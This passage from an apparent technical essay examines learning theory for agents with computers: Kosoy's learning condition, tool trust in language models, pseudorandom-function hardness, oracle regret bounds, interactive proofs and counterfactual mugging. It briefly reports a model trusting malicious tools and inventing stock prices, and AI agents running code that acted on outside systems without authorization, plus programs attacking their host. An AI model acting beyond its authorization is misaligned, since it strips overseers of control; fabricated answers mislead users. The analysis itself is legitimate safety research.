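Models can also trust tools that they shouldn't. In *Know When to Trust the Skill*, Unlu (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 items in which a tool looked relevant but was malicious or out of date. The model chose wrongly every time with an ordinary prompt, and correctly every time with a prompt that told it to weigh its own confidence against its trust in the tool. Removing the part about trust reduced its accuracy to half. On another 50 items, the ordinary prompt led it to invent answers to questions about current events, such as stock prices, instead of calling a tool. This is weak evidence, since Unlu designed both the test and the prompt, and removing two other parts of the prompt made no difference. The test also covers only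 the choice of a tool, not whether a model would notice a wrong result.

With an interpreter, the more common danger is probably a correct result from the wrong program. If the model's code counts all numbers that end in 7 instead of the primes, the interpreter will correctly print 100000. The model then has to detect that this can't be right, since there are only 78,498 primes below a million. Kosoy's agent can be certain that program P outputs 100000 and still doubt the hypothesis that P answers the question. A language model has to make the same distinction, but its usual training rewards only the final answer.

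### How far the formal picture fits

A language model with an interpreter has the same interface as Kosoy's agent. Its training also resembles her later design with a Learner, a Simulator and a Controller. The training algorithm corresponds to the Learner, the practice terminals to the Simulator, and the finished weights to the Controller's program. But Kosoy's design includes a condition for what counts as having learned, and nobody has shown that training a language model meets it.

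The model has no explicit prior over the outputs of programs, but multiplying its probabilities for successive tokens gives a probability distribution over texts. Adding a result to the context conditions this distribution on the result, as Bayes' rule requires. However, the distribution need not be consistent about what a program outputs. The model may predict one output if a question mentions the program's purpose and another if it doesn't, or different outputs for the same program in two conversations. Kosoy's agent rules out such contradictions from the start.

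A language model also has no stated hypothesis class. Its architecture and training data determine which regularities it can learn, but nobody has written those regularities down, so we can't say whether a problem is realizable for the model or how complex a fact about programs is relative to the model. Kosoy's desideratum, which ties the number of samples an agent needs to the prior probability of what it has to learn, therefore can't be stated for such a model.

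A regret bound is still possible, because regret depends only on an agent's behavior. A mathematician could choose a class from outside, such as all programs whose outputs follow an automaton with 100 states, and compare the model's rewards with those of the best policy for each program. Experiments could then estimate the model's regret on some members, but a bound would have to cover all of them, which would require a proof about what the trained network does.

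The model could obtain a narrower guarantee by running an algorithm that already has one. For instance, it could write a program that uses Angluin's L* to study another program and prints the automaton it finds. The guarantees for L* would hold however the model arrived at the idea, but they cover only what happens inside the call. The model still has to recognize that the problem suits L*, write the code correctly, and use the result well.

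## What access to a computer does not provide

An agent and its computer together form a single algorithm. If both run in polynomial time, so does the combined algorithm. The pair therefore cannot solve a learning problem that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, however well the agent chooses which programs to run.

### A machine with a secret key

Cryptography provides problems of this kind. A *pseudorandom function* is a function with a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the function from a truly random one with more than a negligible advantage, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs and receives the outputs.

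Suppose a gambling machine displays a new 128-bit number every day, and a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key determines which of two levers pays 1. The agent knows the function's code but not the key, so it has 2^128 hypotheses, one for each key. This problem is easy in most respects, because it has no traps, one of the hypotheses is true, and each hypothesis is short and quick to run. Each day's result eliminates about half of the remaining wrong keys, so after about 150 days the right key is almost certainly the only one that fits the data.

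But no polynomial-time agent can do much better than guess. Suppose that an agent with a computer wins on a fraction 1/2 + ε of days, averaged over all keys. Someone could then use it to test whether an unknown function f is pseudorandom or truly random:

1. Simulate the agent, its computer and the machine, with f deciding which lever pays.
2. Pick one of the simulated days at random.
3. Guess "pseudorandom" if the agent won on that day, and "random" if it lost.

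If f is truly random, its value on a new number is a coin toss independent of everything the agent has seen or computed, so the agent wins with probability exactly 1/2. If f is pseudorandom, the agent wins with probability 1/2 + ε. The test runs in polynomial time because the agent, the computer and the machine all do, so ε must be negligible by the definition of a pseudorandom function.

Over 1,000 days, a policy that knows the key earns 1,000 points, while any feasible agent earns about 500 on average across keys. The agent's average regret therefore grows by about half a point per day, and for at least one key its regret is at least as high as this average. Trying every key at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years.

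Letting the agent choose the displayed numbers would not help, since the definition of a pseudorandom function already allows for chosen inputs. In learning an automaton, by contrast, the ability to choose inputs determines whether learning is feasible. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) traces hardness results that hold for every form of hypothesis back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, which founded PAC learning theory. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) also uses pseudorandom functions as an extreme example of a hard-to-predict environment.

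The argument assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, which is unproven. If P equaled NP, a fast algorithm could find a key that fits the past results. Servedio explains that every result of this type needs an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP, because otherwise a polynomial-time algorithm could learn any reasonable class of functions. Most cryptographers accept the stronger assumption that pseudorandom functions exist, and much of modern encryption relies on it.

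If they are right, no feasible agent has a useful regret bound over all short, fast programs, since these include one program for every key. Kosoy's desideratum has the same problem. It requires the agent to learn a physical hypothesis from a number of samples that depends on the hypothesis's complexity, here about 128 bits. The agent can get enough samples, but it can't extract the key from them in time.

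### Finding the best hypothesis in one step

An agent could solve the problem of the secret key with an *optimization oracle*, an imaginary computer powerful enough to find, in a single step, the hypothesis that best fits any set of past results. After about 150 days, the agent could query it for the key and win every day from then on.

*The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) proves that even this device does not make learning computationally easy in general. In the paper's setting, a player chooses one of N experts in each round. An adversary then reveals each expert's loss, between 0 and 1, and the player suffers the loss of the expert she chose. Her regret is measured against the best single expert in hindsight. She can look up any expert's loss in one step, and she can also use the oracle in one step to find which expert would have done best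 against any mix of the adversary's moves.

Always following the expert with the best record does not work against an adversary. Suppose there are two experts, and in each round the adversary makes the one who is ahead lose 1 and the other lose nothing. After 100 rounds, a player using this strategy has lost about 100, but each expert has lost only about 50.

Hazan and Koren found an algorithm that brings the average regret per round below ε in a total time proportional to √N/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. It tracks the experts who have recently led. If there are too many, it also follows a random sample of about √N experts, which probably includes one of the last √N leaders. Hazan and Koren also proved that no algorithm can do much better, because getting the average regret below 1/16 over at least 20 rounds takes a total time of about √N, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

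The following times ignore constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε, and assume a billion steps per second:

| Problem | Total time grows as | N = 2^100 | N = 2^200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary, no oracle | N | 40 trillion years | 5 × 10^43 years |
| Adversary, with oracle | √N | 13 days | 40 trillion years |
| Random data, with oracle | log N | Under a microsecond | Under a microsecond |

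The lower bound comes from a search problem on a landscape of N points with a single peak, where each point has about log N neighbors. A searcher can ask for the height of any point and must find out whether the peak's height is even. For some landscapes, this takes about √N questions. Hazan and Koren turn the landscape into a two-player game in which the best reply to any set of points is the highest point among them and their neighbors. The oracle therefore reveals only one step uphill at a time. If two players with low regret played this game against each other, their average payoff would soon show whether the peak's height was even. Since this would solve the search problem, the players must take about √N steps.

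This is a limit on total running time, not on the number of calls to the oracle, as Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026) point out in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*. They also prove a limit on calls. If a learner makes only Q calls over T rounds, and Q is much smaller than √T, its regret is at least on the order of T/Q, even for some very simple classes. With 100 calls in a million rounds, regret is at least on the order of 10,000.

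*Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls in Online and Transductive Online Learning* (2025) gives another limit. A learner that knows its hypotheses only through the oracle may have to make on the order of 2^d mistakes where the best possible learner would make d. For d = 20, that is on the order of a million mistakes.

However, these limits don't apply directly to Kosoy's agent, which can read the code of its hypotheses and might find a shortcut there. They also assume an adversary who chooses everything. *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (2026) considers a milder case, in which situations arrive at random and the adversary chooses only the outcomes. An oracle helps much more in this case. For a finite set of policies, regret grows as T^(2/3) with a few oracle calls per round, even if the learner doesn't know how the situations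 are drawn. The argument about the secret key doesn't depend on how the agent accesses its hypotheses, so it is the more serious limit for an agent with an ordinary computer.

### A guarantee relative to what the agent can compute

Kosoy replies that she never wanted an absolute guarantee. Of her three benchmarks for regret, she prefers the one that compares the agent with policies that can use the computer but don't already know every program's output, because an agent shouldn't be penalized for failing to do what no agent in its position could do.

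Whether this excuses the agent at the machine depends on how its designer divides up the hypotheses. If each key is a separate hypothesis, the best policy for the true hypothesis already contains the key and wins every day, so the agent's regret still grows by half a point per day.

Suppose instead that the designer uses one metalaw for all the keys. Under this metalaw, the key is random and the computer reports outputs correctly, but Murphy chooses the outputs. The comparison policy now has to search for the key by running the program with different keys, and Murphy can make the outputs for wrong keys useless as clues. With a billion runs, the policy's chance of trying the right key is about 3 in 10^30. Its guarantee over 1,000 days is therefore about 500, so an agent that guesses has almost no regret.

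The relative guarantee is therefore consistent with the lower bounds, but it does not cover simple regularities that the designer left out of the class, and the designer has to leave out any regularity that would take too long to find. Classes based on small automata are candidates because algorithms can learn some of them efficiently. Regret bounds do not establish whether such classes describe enough of the world to be useful.

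### Programs that never halt

The computer can report that a program has halted, but never that it will run forever. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upward until it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program never halts, and the agent only ever learns that it has not halted yet.

No algorithm can predict which programs halt, so an agent can keep learning new facts about halting forever. But Kosoy asked whether these facts have any structure or are mostly noise. Tossing a coin forever would also produce new facts with nothing to understand about them.

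In one sense, all the facts about halting can be computed from a random sequence of bits. Chaitin's constant is the probability that a program halts if coin tosses determine its bits. Anyone who knew the first n bits of this number could find out which programs of up to n bits halt by running all programs in parallel and adding up the probabilities of those that had halted. Once the total reached the value given by those n bits, no other program of up to n bits could halt, because that would push the total too high. The bits of Chaitin's constant are random in Martin-Löf's sense, so no algorithm can find a pattern in them.

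Kosoy considered this answer uninteresting because it ignores limits on computing power. She also noticed that the procedure may run forever if it receives the wrong bits. She then looked for a definition that would suit agents with limited resources and incomplete hypotheses.

### Does mathematics run out of structure?

Kosoy conjectures that an agent never runs out of regularities to discover in the outputs of programs. This conjecture is her third attempt at such a definition.

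Her first attempt requires every true hypothesis to have a more specific true version that predicts at least one more bit. This requirement is easy to prove, since no computable hypothesis predicts every output, but a version that only memorizes one more output is enough to satisfy it.

Her second attempt requires infinitely many new bits. This requirement would be meaningful for an ordinary sequence of bits. In one such sequence, the bit at position n depends only on how many times 2 divides n. The odd positions all share one bit, positions 2, 6, 10 and so on share a second, and positions 4, 12, 20 and so on share a third. A small automaton can express any one of these regularities. If the shared bits follow no computable pattern, no automaton can express all the regularities, so there is always another one to find.

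For programs, the second attempt fails, because a single memorized fact such as 2 + 2 = 4 can yield infinitely many predictions.

The third version requires that the agent could not have reached the more specific hypothesis, or an even more specific one, by adding a finite number of observations to the original hypothesis. Kosoy allows two ways to add an observation to a credal set. The agent can discard every distribution that gives the observed result less than some chosen probability. Or, if every distribution gives the result a positive probability, the agent can update each by Bayes' rule.

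Suppose the original hypothesis already implies that a program of the form "if S then output 0" outputs 0 whenever S is true. Adding the observation that 2 + 2 = 4 then yields all the predictions about programs that test whether 2 + 2 = 4, so those predictions don't count as new structure. But if the hypothesis leaves the outputs of two programs, P1 and P2, entirely to Murphy, the claim that they always agree is new structure, because after any finite number of matching outputs, Murphy could still make them differ on the next input.

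This example concerns a single hypothesis that lacks one equivalence, whereas Kosoy's conjecture, which she has not proved, covers every true hypothesis, however much it already includes. If the conjecture is false, an agent could in principle reach a point where running more programs gave it only isolated facts. If it is true, there is always another regularity to find, but the conjecture does not imply that the agent could find it in a reasonable time or earn more reward by knowing it.

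### Running a program is also an action

A program uses electricity and memory when it runs, and on a networked computer it can change files or send messages elsewhere. AI developers disclosed in 2026 that agents running code had acted on outside systems without authorization.

To let the agent experiment freely, Kosoy's learning condition leaves out both the physical effects of a computation on the world and any harm in the computation itself. For example, a very detailed simulation of a person in pain might be bad even if nothing outside the computer changed.

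Even if most programs are harmless, an agent that runs many of them may not be safe. If one program in 10,000 does lasting damage, an agent that runs 20,000 randomly chosen programs has an 86% chance of running at least one that does. Such a program is a trap, and the agent can't learn to avoid it by trial and error.

Kosoy acknowledges that a program might behave like an agent and attack the system around it. She considers this unlikely during training because, in her design, nothing on the Simulator can observe the outside world, so a program there would have little chance to learn how to attack a computer. After training, the danger would come from the program that the Controller runs, and her condition counts the effects of that program's choices. She also suggests giving the agent a way to make itself safer, though she thinks this would probably require a carefully designed prior.

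Her argument depends on keeping the training computer isolated. It is much less reassuring about an agent that, as in her original design, switches between running programs and acting in the world, because that agent's programs can use what it has observed.

### Checking the computer's answers

The computer may also return a wrong result because it is faulty or because someone else controls it. Kosoy's learning condition covers only agents whose computers work properly. Some answers are easy to check, such as the factors of a 600-digit number, which the agent can multiply. But if the computer returns 12 solutions as the full list for a formula with 100 variables, the agent can check those 12 and still not know whether there are others.

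An *interactive proof* lets a weak checker verify such a claim by asking a powerful computer a series of random questions. The checker almost always rejects a false claim, and always accepts a true one if the computer follows the protocol. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published a method for checking long sums, now called the sumcheck protocol.

As a small example, let g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3. The sum of g over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1 is 3 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 16. Suppose the computer returns 17. All arithmetic below is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 matters.

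1. The checker asks for the sum over y, with x left open. The correct answer is 4x + 6, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 16. To support its claim, the computer has to send a different line, such as 5x + 6, whose values add up to 17.
2. The checker picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 10. The false line gives 56, so the computer is now committed to the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 56. The true sum is 46.
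3. The checker asks for g(10, y), with y left open. The correct answer is 20y + 13, but the computer again has to send something else, such as 30y + 13.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 7, and calculates g(10, 7) itself. The result is 52, whereas the false line gives 21, so the checker rejects the claim.

Two different lines have the same value at no more than one of the 101 points. The computer therefore has at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection in each round, or about 2% overall.

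With 100 variables, the sum has 2^100 terms, but the checker needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of the formula. If no variable appears with a power above 3 and the modulus is a prime near 2^61, the checker accepts a false claim with probability less than one in a quadrillion. To count the solutions of a logical formula, the checker can replace "not a" with 1 − a and "a and b" with ab, so that each solution adds 1 to the sum and every other assignment adds 0. Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

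The computer does most of the work. To answer correctly in the example with 100 variables, it may have to add up an astronomical number of terms, and no known method does this quickly in general. The protocol lets a weak agent trust a powerful computer's answers, but the agent still needs access to such a computer.

In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed interactive proofs for computations that take only polynomial time. An honest computer can carry out its side of the proof in polynomial time too. If the computation consists mostly of steps that can run in parallel, the agent needs little more time to check the proof than to read the input. The computer still has to do extra work to prove its answer, and in practice this is often far more work than running the program. The agent also has to keep each random choice secret until the computer has committed to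 its previous answer.

Such a proof shows only that the program produces the reported output. That output may still not answer the agent's question, as when a language model runs the wrong code.

### When it may be unwise to update

Acting on a correct result can still leave an agent worse off if someone else predicts how the agent will respond to it. In *counterfactual mugging*, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails.

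Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. After tails, an agent that has updated on the result expects only to lose $100 by paying, so it refuses. An *updateless* agent pays because it follows the policy that was best according to its initial beliefs.

Nesov then replaced the coin with a digit of π. If the digit is even, the predictor asks for $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had it been even. An agent that has not computed the digit gives each case a probability of one half, so it prefers a policy of paying. If it then runs the program, sees that the digit is even and updates on the result, it refuses to pay.

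This is an exception to the rule that a free computation never has negative value. The rule assumes that an agent can ignore the result, but an agent that always updates can't, and the predictor's payment depends on whether the agent can ignore it.

It is not obvious what the agent would have done if an odd digit had been even. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which reports on discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an attempt to rank contradictory mathematical theories by how many consistency conditions they satisfy. The attempt runs into this problem because the predictor has to evaluate what the agent would do if the digit were different.

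For an agent with a computer, the predictor can make the question definite by simulating the agent and having the simulated computer report that the digit is even. This also gives the agent a reason to pay that doesn't require it to stick to its initial beliefs. When the agent sees the report "even", it can't tell whether the report is true or it is in a simulation where the report is false. This reason disappears if the agent can check the digit without the computer.

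The online post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that if an agent is willing to bet on digits of π, consistency seems to require it to keep its initial beliefs about mathematics forever. It would then have to pay even when the fact in question had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. A commenter objects that the problem is not well defined when the coin is a mathematical fact.

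An agent that kept its initial beliefs in every situation would have no use for a computer, because it would never act on the results. Demski had noticed this tension between being updateless and learning. Kosoy thinks her learning condition may resolve it. She considers a series of these games, one for each length of training, and claims that her agents would pay if each game used a new digit, but not if every game used the same one.

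Suppose an agent plays 1,000 games that all use the same digit, and the digit is even. If the agent always pays, it loses $100,000 and gains nothing. The hypothesis that the digit is even is true and easy to learn, and under it the agent loses $100 in every game, so its average regret would never shrink. To meet the learning condition, the agent has to stop paying.

If each game uses a new digit, about half of the digits are odd. An agent that always pays loses about $50,000 on the even ones and wins about $5 million on the odd ones. It can compute each digit in turn, but memorizing any finite number of digits leaves infinitely many games undecided. If the digits have no pattern it can learn, its best hypothesis gives each digit a 50% chance of being odd. Under that hypothesis, paying earns an average of $4,950 more per game than refusing. The agent therefore pays, even in a game where it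 has already run the program and knows that it will get nothing back.

Kosoy expects the same behavior if the digit changes only once every k games, for some fixed k. She has not proved these claims, and she leaves open exactly what makes a digit "new". It may not be enough that the agent has never computed the digit. If the predictor used successive digits of 1/7, which repeat every six places, the agent could soon predict the rest.
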